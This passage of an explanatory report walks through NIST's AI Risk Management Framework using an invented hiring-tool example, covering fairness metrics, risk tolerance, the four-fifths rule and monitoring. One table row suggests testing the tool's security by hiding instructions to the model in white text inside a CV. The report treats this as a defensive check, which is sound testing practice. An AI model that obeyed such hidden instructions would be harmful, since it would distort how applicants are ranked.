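| Value chain and component integration | Outside data, models or software that nobody has properly checked |

Homogenization may be the least familiar of these, and it applies to hiring. Suppose a qualified person applies to five employers, each with its own recruiters, who wrongly reject a fifth of qualified applicants. If the recruiters' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five employers reject the applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same tool, which has the same error rate and makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 1 in 5. No employer could detect this difference from its own test results alone.

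NIST's generative AI profile came out before companies widely used agents, and its next profile is about a sector rather than agents. On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Sheh and Stanley (2026) explain in *Concept Note* that the profile is to cover AI in industrial control systems as well as in ordinary information technology. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) gives examples of the intended uses, including optimization systems that fail gradually under bad conditions and alert a human supervisor. NIST's overview page lists the concept note but no draft of the profile. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of US critical infrastructure are already adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

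NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, a preliminary draft, sounds like part of the same series but adapts a different document, the agency's Cybersecurity Framework.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have written their own profiles, one for general-purpose AI models in 2023 and another for agents in 2026. The 2023 profile is firmer than NIST on risk tolerance because it advises developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk under MAP 1.5, though developers still choose what those thresholds are.

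### Mapping a hiring tool

MAP has five categories: context, categorization of the system, benefits and costs, components, and impacts. The hiring example shows what an organization might write under each. Its employer, vendor and figures are all invented. The employer receives about 400 applications for each customer-service vacancy and is considering a tool to rank them.

| Category | Subject | The employer's entry |
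|---|---|---|
| MAP 1, context | Purpose | Rank applicants for customer-service jobs so that recruiters can choose whom to interview; not for promotions or dismissals |
| MAP 1, context | Users | Six recruiters, who may assume that the ranking is more objective than their own judgement |
| MAP 1, context | People affected | All applicants, including those whose applications no recruiter opens |
| MAP 2, categorization | Task and method | A machine-learning model that predicts which applicants recruiters would favour |
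| MAP 2, categorization | Known limits | No vendor tests on people with career breaks or foreign qualifications |
| MAP 3, benefits and costs | Human review | Recruiters read the top 100 applications and a random 20 of the rest |
| MAP 4, components | Outside parts | Another company's language model reads the CVs; its training data are unknown |
| MAP 5, impacts | Main harm | Qualified people lose a chance of a job, perhaps more often in some groups; likelihood unknown until testing |

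The vendor reports 91% agreement with recruiters' past choices but has no figures on wrongly rejected applicants. The employer writes "unknown" in both places where it lacks information. This is better than leaving them blank, because each "unknown" marks something to ask the vendor about or test.

The human review in this entry offers limited reassurance because it still leaves 280 applications unread. Reviewing the random 20 won't protect many of the people the tool ranks low, but over several vacancies it will show whether the tool is ranking good applicants too low.

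MAP 3 also calls for a comparison with appropriate benchmarks. At five minutes each, reading all 400 applications takes about 33 hours, while reading 120 takes 10, so the tool saves about 23 hours compared with reading them all. Suppose the employer could instead use a short form about the job's basic requirements to narrow the pool to 240 applications, which would take 20 hours to read. Compared with the form, the tool saves only 10 hours. The employer has to weigh that smaller benefit against the harm listed under MAP 5.

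### A bank regulator's risk tiers

"Categorization" in MAP 2 means describing a system's tasks, methods and limits, not sorting systems into high, medium and low risk. NIST provides no risk tiers in the core. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a framework that does define tiers. It is for examiners who review banks' use of "super intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI.

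The OCC suggests classifying a use by its possible consequences, how much the bank lets the system decide, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by the system's technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether a decision can be reversed and how sensitive the data are.

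The OCC's factors would be useful outside banking too. Under them, the employer's ranking tool deserves much more care than its technology alone would suggest. It only produces an ordered list, but it affects people's livelihoods, no recruiter reads most of the applications, and a rejected applicant rarely gets a second chance at the same job.

Still, the OCC has not settled what NIST left open. It calls its tiers "illustrative", and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with the document. The OCC's framework is also aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, and conventional models have separate guidance. Even binding tiers would only establish how carefully an organization should control a system. The organization would still need a risk tolerance to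 decide how much harm to accept.

### A tolerance set before testing

For the hiring tool, the employer chooses this tolerance: the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected may differ between groups by at most 5 percentage points. For each group, it will calculate:

wrongful rejection rate = qualified applicants the tool rejects ÷ all qualified applicants

An applicant counts as qualified if two recruiters who have not seen the ranking agree that the person meets the job's written requirements. The tool "rejects" anyone it ranks outside the top 100. It passes if it wrongly rejects 12% of qualified applicants in one group and 16% in another, a gap of 4 percentage points, but fails if those rates are 12% and 18%.

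The employer chose the 5-point limit; NIST does not set one. Under this limit, the employer will accept up to five more wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants in one group than in another. Some people would find that too lenient, and the executive who signs it should be ready to defend it. The employer has also chosen to measure fairness by "equal opportunity", as in the earlier loan example, so it would need a separate check for differences in overall selection rates.

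The limit also does not restrict how many mistakes the tool makes in total. A tool that wrongly rejected half the qualified applicants in every group would have a gap of zero. The employer therefore needs to compare the tool's overall error rate with its recruiters' error rate, which is another use for the benchmarks in MAP 3.

The employer writes down the limit, the definition of "qualified" and the groups it will compare before it runs any test. If it waited until a trial showed a gap of 8 points, it might already have spent $60,000 and trained six recruiters, and a limit of 10 points would start to look reasonable. It could also redefine "qualified" until the gap shrank. NIST places the tolerance in MAP, which normally comes before MEASURE, but lets organizations perform the functions in any order. A company that sets its tolerance last breaks no rule in the framework, so the date on the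 document is worth checking. If the employer later has a good reason to change the limit, it can record the reason and have the same executive sign again.

### The first decision

After MAP, an organization should know enough to make what NIST calls an initial "go/no-go" decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. This includes deciding whether it needs AI for the job at all. The employer could reasonably stop here and use the form, which would add 10 hours of reading per vacancy but avoid the risk of a biased ranking model. The form could still exclude good applicants if its questions were badly chosen.

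An employer that maps a tool after buying it can still decline to use it, but doing so is much harder because someone would have to admit to wasting the money. The vendor also has less reason to answer awkward questions. The map then tends to describe what the company has already decided to do.

In the example, the employer completes the Map function before it signs a contract. It decides that saving 10 hours per vacancy justifies using the tool if the tool stays within the tolerance, and it buys the tool on a one-year contract. The vendor must give notice of any change to the model, let the employer run the tool on past applications, and accept cancellation if the results exceed the limit. Recruiters may not use the tool on live applications until the employer has those results.

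## Testing a system and acting on the results: the Measure and Manage functions

The employer now has a written risk tolerance, a contract it can cancel, and a map with several unknowns. In the MEASURE function it tests the hiring tool, and in the MANAGE function it decides what to do about the results. NIST wants organizations to test a system before deployment and regularly while it is in use.

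### Choosing what to measure

MEASURE 1 covers the choice of metrics. An organization starts with the most significant risks it identified under the Map function and documents those it will not or cannot measure. The employer would document that it cannot measure bias in the training data of the language model that reads the CVs, because nobody will tell it what those data are. It would also document that it cannot measure how well rejected applicants would have done the job, because it never hired them.

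NIST suggests that an organization record the metrics it considered but did not use, and its reasons for choosing the others. This record makes it harder to hide a failed test.

### Testing the seven characteristics

MEASURE 2, which covers evaluation, has 13 subcategories, more than any other category. Subcategories 2.5 to 2.11 each cover one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

| Subcategory | Characteristic | Result NIST calls for | A check on the hiring tool |
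|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Valid and reliable | Show that the system is valid and reliable | Compare its choices with recruiters' judgement of past applicants |
| 2.6 | Safe | Show that it is safe, within the risk tolerance and able to fail safely | Submit unreadable files and see whether it flags them or ranks them last |
| 2.7 | Secure and resilient | Evaluate and document | Hide instructions to the model in a CV, in white text |
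| 2.8 | Accountable and transparent | Examine and document the risks | Trace one rejection to a person who can reverse it |
| 2.9 | Explainable and interpretable | Explain and validate the model; interpret its output | Change one line of a CV and see whether the score moves as the explanation implies |
| 2.10 | Privacy-enhanced | Examine and document the risk | Find out whether the vendor keeps the CVs or trains on them |
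| 2.11 | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Evaluate and document | Compare error and selection rates by group |

MEASURE 2.5 and 2.6 require the system to be shown to be valid, reliable and safe, but 2.11 requires the organization only to evaluate fairness and document the results. A tool that rejects qualified people three times as often in one group as in another satisfies 2.11 once the organization documents that finding. Any obligation to fix the problem has to come from MANAGE, the law or the organization's own risk tolerance.

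The other subcategories mostly concern how to run the tests. For example, people in a test should represent the relevant population (2.2), and test conditions should resemble those in which the organization will use the system (2.3).

### The hiring tool's results

Before testing the tool on 1,000 past applicants, the employer replaces its "top 100" rule with a fixed score, because those applicants had applied for vacancies of different sizes. The executive signs the change. Anyone above that score advances to a recruiter.

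| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, advanced | 270 | 140 |
| Qualified, rejected | 30 | 60 |
| Unqualified, advanced | 30 | 20 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 270 | 180 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

The tool is right about 860 of the 1,000 people, so its accuracy is 86%. Other measures give very different impressions of it.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
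| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 10 points apart |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% | Ratio of 0.80 |
| Share of advanced applicants who are qualified | 90% | 87.5% | 2.5 points apart |
| Share of unqualified applicants who advance | 10% | 10% | Equal |
| Share of qualified applicants the tool rejects | 10% | 30% | 20 points apart |

The ratio of selection rates just meets the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law under which a ratio below 0.80 suggests discrimination. But the tool fails the employer's own test because the gap in wrongful rejections is 20 percentage points, and the limit is 5.

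Selection rates measure the share of applicants who advance, whether or not they are qualified. If the tool had advanced the same qualified applicants and no unqualified ones, it would have made fewer errors but failed the four-fifths rule, because the selection rates would have been 45% and 35%, a ratio of 0.78.

An employer that chose its metric after seeing these results could have picked the selection ratio and declared the tool fair.

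### The legal standing of the four-fifths rule

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which NIST (2022) quotes in its report on bias in AI. It is a rough guide, because the ratio would have been below 0.80 if the tool had advanced one fewer person from group B. A difference this large would also arise by chance in only about one in 500 tests if the underlying selection rates were equal. NIST reports that federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must show practical as well as statistical significance, so the same results could look better for the employer in one court than in another.

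The rule's standing weakened in 2026. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The dispute is about "disparate impact", the principle that a hiring practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages one group more than others, even without proof of intent. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations.

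The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, also plans to withdraw them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent its proposal to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC had projected a final rule for November 2026, effective January 2027, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

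Employers would be unwise to stop checking selection rates. The employment lawyer Christopher Patrick explains in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion did not change the statute or the regulations, and that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* adds that some state laws may require employers to collect the data. A disparate-impact case now heading to the Supreme Court could also affect employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that analyzing selection rates is a statistical method, not a theory of liability. So an employer can use it to find a problem whatever happens to the guidelines.

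### Checking the measurements

MEASURE 4 covers whether the measurements work, and overlaps with 1.2 and 2.13. In the hiring test, the weak point is the recruiters' judgement of who is qualified. Suppose they share the tool's bias and wrongly mark as unqualified 20 of the 60 qualified people it rejected in group B. The measured rate of wrongful rejections would then fall from 30% to 22% (40 of 180), although the tool had not changed. NIST recommends consulting domain experts and affected communities. For the hiring test, managers who supervise customer-service staff could judge a sample of the applications again.

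Outside tests can help with some of this work. In *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, Kelley (2026) reports that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will supply exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. Data that developers have not seen make it harder for a model to score well by memorizing answers. But the employer could not learn how the whole hiring tool treats applicants from a good grade for the language model inside it.

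### Four responses to a failed test

In MANAGE 1, an organization decides whether a system achieves its purpose and whether it should go ahead, ranks the risks, and chooses a response to the serious ones. NIST says it can mitigate, transfer, avoid, or accept a risk.

| Response | What the employer could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigate | Have the vendor retrain the model | Some wrongful rejections |
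| Transfer | Have the vendor or an insurer cover legal claims | All the wrongful rejections |
| Avoid | Drop the tool and use the short form | The form's own mistakes |
| Accept | Use the tool as it is and record the decision | The whole 20-point gap |

Transferring a risk can make it look smaller than it is. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook chapter on responses, suggests reviewing insurance policies, warranties and contracts as ways to transfer risk. These can protect the employer's money, but they don't help the 90 qualified people the tool rejected. Accepting the tool as it stands would break the employer's own limit.

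The employer chooses mitigation. Its recruiters read the 60 wrongly rejected applications from group B and find that many list foreign qualifications, a case the vendor had never tested. The vendor retrains the model with more CVs of this kind. The employer doesn't give the vendor the 1,000 test applications, because a model trained on them could learn the answers.

In the second test, the tool wrongly rejects 33 of 300 qualified people in group A (11%) and 24 of 200 in group B (12%), so the gap is now 1 point. It rejects far fewer qualified people in group B than before, but three more in group A. The tool also advances 80 unqualified people instead of 50, so recruiters have more to read. If 48 of the 80 are in group A and 32 in group B, the selection rates are 52.5% and 52%. Overall accuracy rises only from 86% to 86.3%, so a vendor that tracked only accuracy would have seen almost no improvement.

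Although the system passed, the true gap could still exceed 5 points. NIST wants test results to include measures of uncertainty, and with this many qualified applicants the margin of error on the gap is about 6 points either way. If the measured gap stayed at 1 point, the employer would need slightly more than twice as many applicants to rule out a true gap above 5 points with 95% confidence.

### Comparing the tool with the alternatives

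Under MANAGE 2.1, an organization also considers alternatives that don't use AI. The employer applies the short form to the same 1,000 people and looks up which of them its recruiters originally turned down.

| Option | Qualified people rejected, out of 500 | Gap between groups | Reading time for 400 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool before retraining | 90 | 20 points | 17 hours |
| Tool after retraining | 57 | 1 point | 19 hours |
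| Short form | 79 | 2 points | 20 hours |
| Recruiters read everything | 51 | 3 points | 33 hours |

The times for the tool include recruiters reading a random 20 of the applications it rejects. When the employer mapped the tool, it expected to save 10 hours per vacancy compared with the form. The new cutoff and the retraining have reduced that saving to about one hour, so the original reason for buying the tool has nearly gone. The reason for using it now is that it rejects 22 fewer qualified people than the form does. Reading every application would prevent another six qualified people from being rejected, but would take 14 more hours per vacancy.

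The executive approves the tool for six months, on condition that the employer then repeats the test with at least 2,100 applicants. Another executive could reasonably have refused because the tool saves little time.

### Two definitions of residual risk

The employer records a residual risk of 57 wrongful rejections per 1,000 applicants, down from 90. Whether that entry is right depends on which of the framework's two definitions the employer follows. Section 1.2.3 defines residual risk as the risk remaining after treatment, which includes the 57. MANAGE 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Because the employer mitigated wrongful rejection by retraining the model, on a literal reading it could leave out all 57 and list only untreated risks.

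The Playbook points towards a middle position by suggesting that organizations note which risks they have accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated. An organization could still argue that a thoroughly mitigated risk needs no entry. The word "sum" is also hard to apply, because wrongful rejections and leaked CVs have no common unit.

Another gap in MANAGE 1.4 is that it covers residual risks only to organizations that acquire a system and to its end users. The hiring tool's end users are recruiters, so the wording leaves out applicants the tool rejects, although section 1.2.3 mentions affected individuals. An employer should use the definition in 1.2.3, list each remaining risk separately, and say who bears it.

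### Shutdown and outside suppliers

MANAGE 2 also covers keeping a system useful, responding to unforeseen risks, and shutting it down. NIST lists several situations that may call for a shutdown, including risks above the organization's tolerance, repairs beyond its capacity, and a looming risk that nobody can fix in time. The employer decides that the head of recruiting can switch the tool off without a meeting, and that recruiters will then use the form. It also sets conditions for restarting the tool, so that nobody does so just because of pressure to fill a vacancy.

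NIST advises organizations that shut down a system to preserve material for forensic, regulatory and legal review. The employer therefore needs to keep the rankings and the model's version number. If it deleted them along with the tool, it could not find out who had lost a chance at a job.

MANAGE 3 covers outside suppliers. NIST recommends applying the organization's own risk tolerance to third-party systems and monitoring any pre-trained models inside them. The hiring tool's vendor must announce changes to its model, but the company that supplies the language model inside the tool may update it without telling anyone. The employer can easily check for this by running the same 50 old applications through the tool every month and asking why if their scores change without an announced update.

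### Monitoring and incidents

Both functions include monitoring. In MEASURE 3 the organization tracks risks, and in MANAGE 4 it acts on what it learns. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI and gives some support for continuously monitoring and updating AI security after release. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. NIST's result concerns security, but the hiring tool's fairness can also change as applicants, jobs and models change.

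The random sample of 20 applications per vacancy is a weak monitor. At the rates in the second test, each sample would include only two or three qualified people. After ten vacancies, the employer would have found about 24 qualified people, and its estimate of the gap between groups would have a margin of error of about 9 points. That is precise enough to detect a very large gap but not to enforce a 5-point limit, which is another reason for the full retest.

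Complaints can reveal problems sooner. MEASURE 3.3 calls for a process that lets affected people report problems and appeal, and NIST suggests measuring whether they know the process exists. If the employer received no appeals in six months, the tool might be working well, or rejected applicants might not know that software had ranked them.

Suppose an applicant appeals, and a recruiter discovers that the tool cannot read two-column CVs. Under MANAGE 4.3, the employer should track the error, recover from it and tell those affected. The same fault may have harmed dozens of other applicants, so correcting one person's score would not be enough. NIST suggests keeping a database of errors and near misses that records the date, the number of reports, the severity and the response.

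It is less clear which company should do what, because the fault could lie in the employer's settings, the vendor's software or the language model. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 participants on 14 May about attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It identifies areas for future work, including clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, better information sharing, and an update to NIST's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents. Until such guidance exists, the employer can specify in its contract who investigates a fault and how quickly.

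### Evidence on whether the framework reduces harm

In section 4, NIST promised to evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems, and said it intended to share the results broadly. NIST's notice about the current revision cites the White House's instructions, not findings about how well version 1.0 has worked.

NIST lists nine benefits that users of the framework should expect, such as better processes, stronger engagement with interested parties and more capacity for testing. The list does not include a reduction in the number of people harmed. Better testing should help reduce that number, but an organization could have all nine benefits and still leave a harmful system in use.

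Surveys of adoption would not show whether the framework reduces harm, since a company's claim to use it reveals little. Comparing adopters with other companies can overstate the framework's benefit, because companies that volunteer for risk management were probably more careful to begin with. Incident counts can understate the benefit. A company that records 5 incidents in the year before adoption and 40 in the year after may have caused less harm but started looking for it.

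A stronger study would track organizations that adopt the framework at different times and measure an outcome, such as the wrongful rejection rate, in the same way before and after adoption. The role-playing study by Simons and Broniatowski examined how well the guidance fits difficult cases, not whether using it reduces harm. The improvement in the hiring example is invented, and a careful employer could have achieved it with a good test and a good contract without reading the framework.

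One criticism of the framework is that it rewards paperwork. The text gives this some support, since 15 of the 22 MEASURE subcategories mention documentation and several call for no particular test result. NIST responds that documentation makes tests repeatable, improves human review and strengthens accountability. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US privacy and civil liberties group EPIC, is also more favourable, and reads MEASURE as urging companies to build and deploy carefully and to test regularly.

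The defence is convincing when someone uses the records to challenge a decision, as when the employer's dated tolerance kept it from treating the four-fifths result as a pass. The charge is stronger when the records are filed and never used, which MEASURE 2.11 allows. Because a documented 20-point gap might later help a rejected applicant in court, the company has a reason to fix the gap but also a reason not to measure it.
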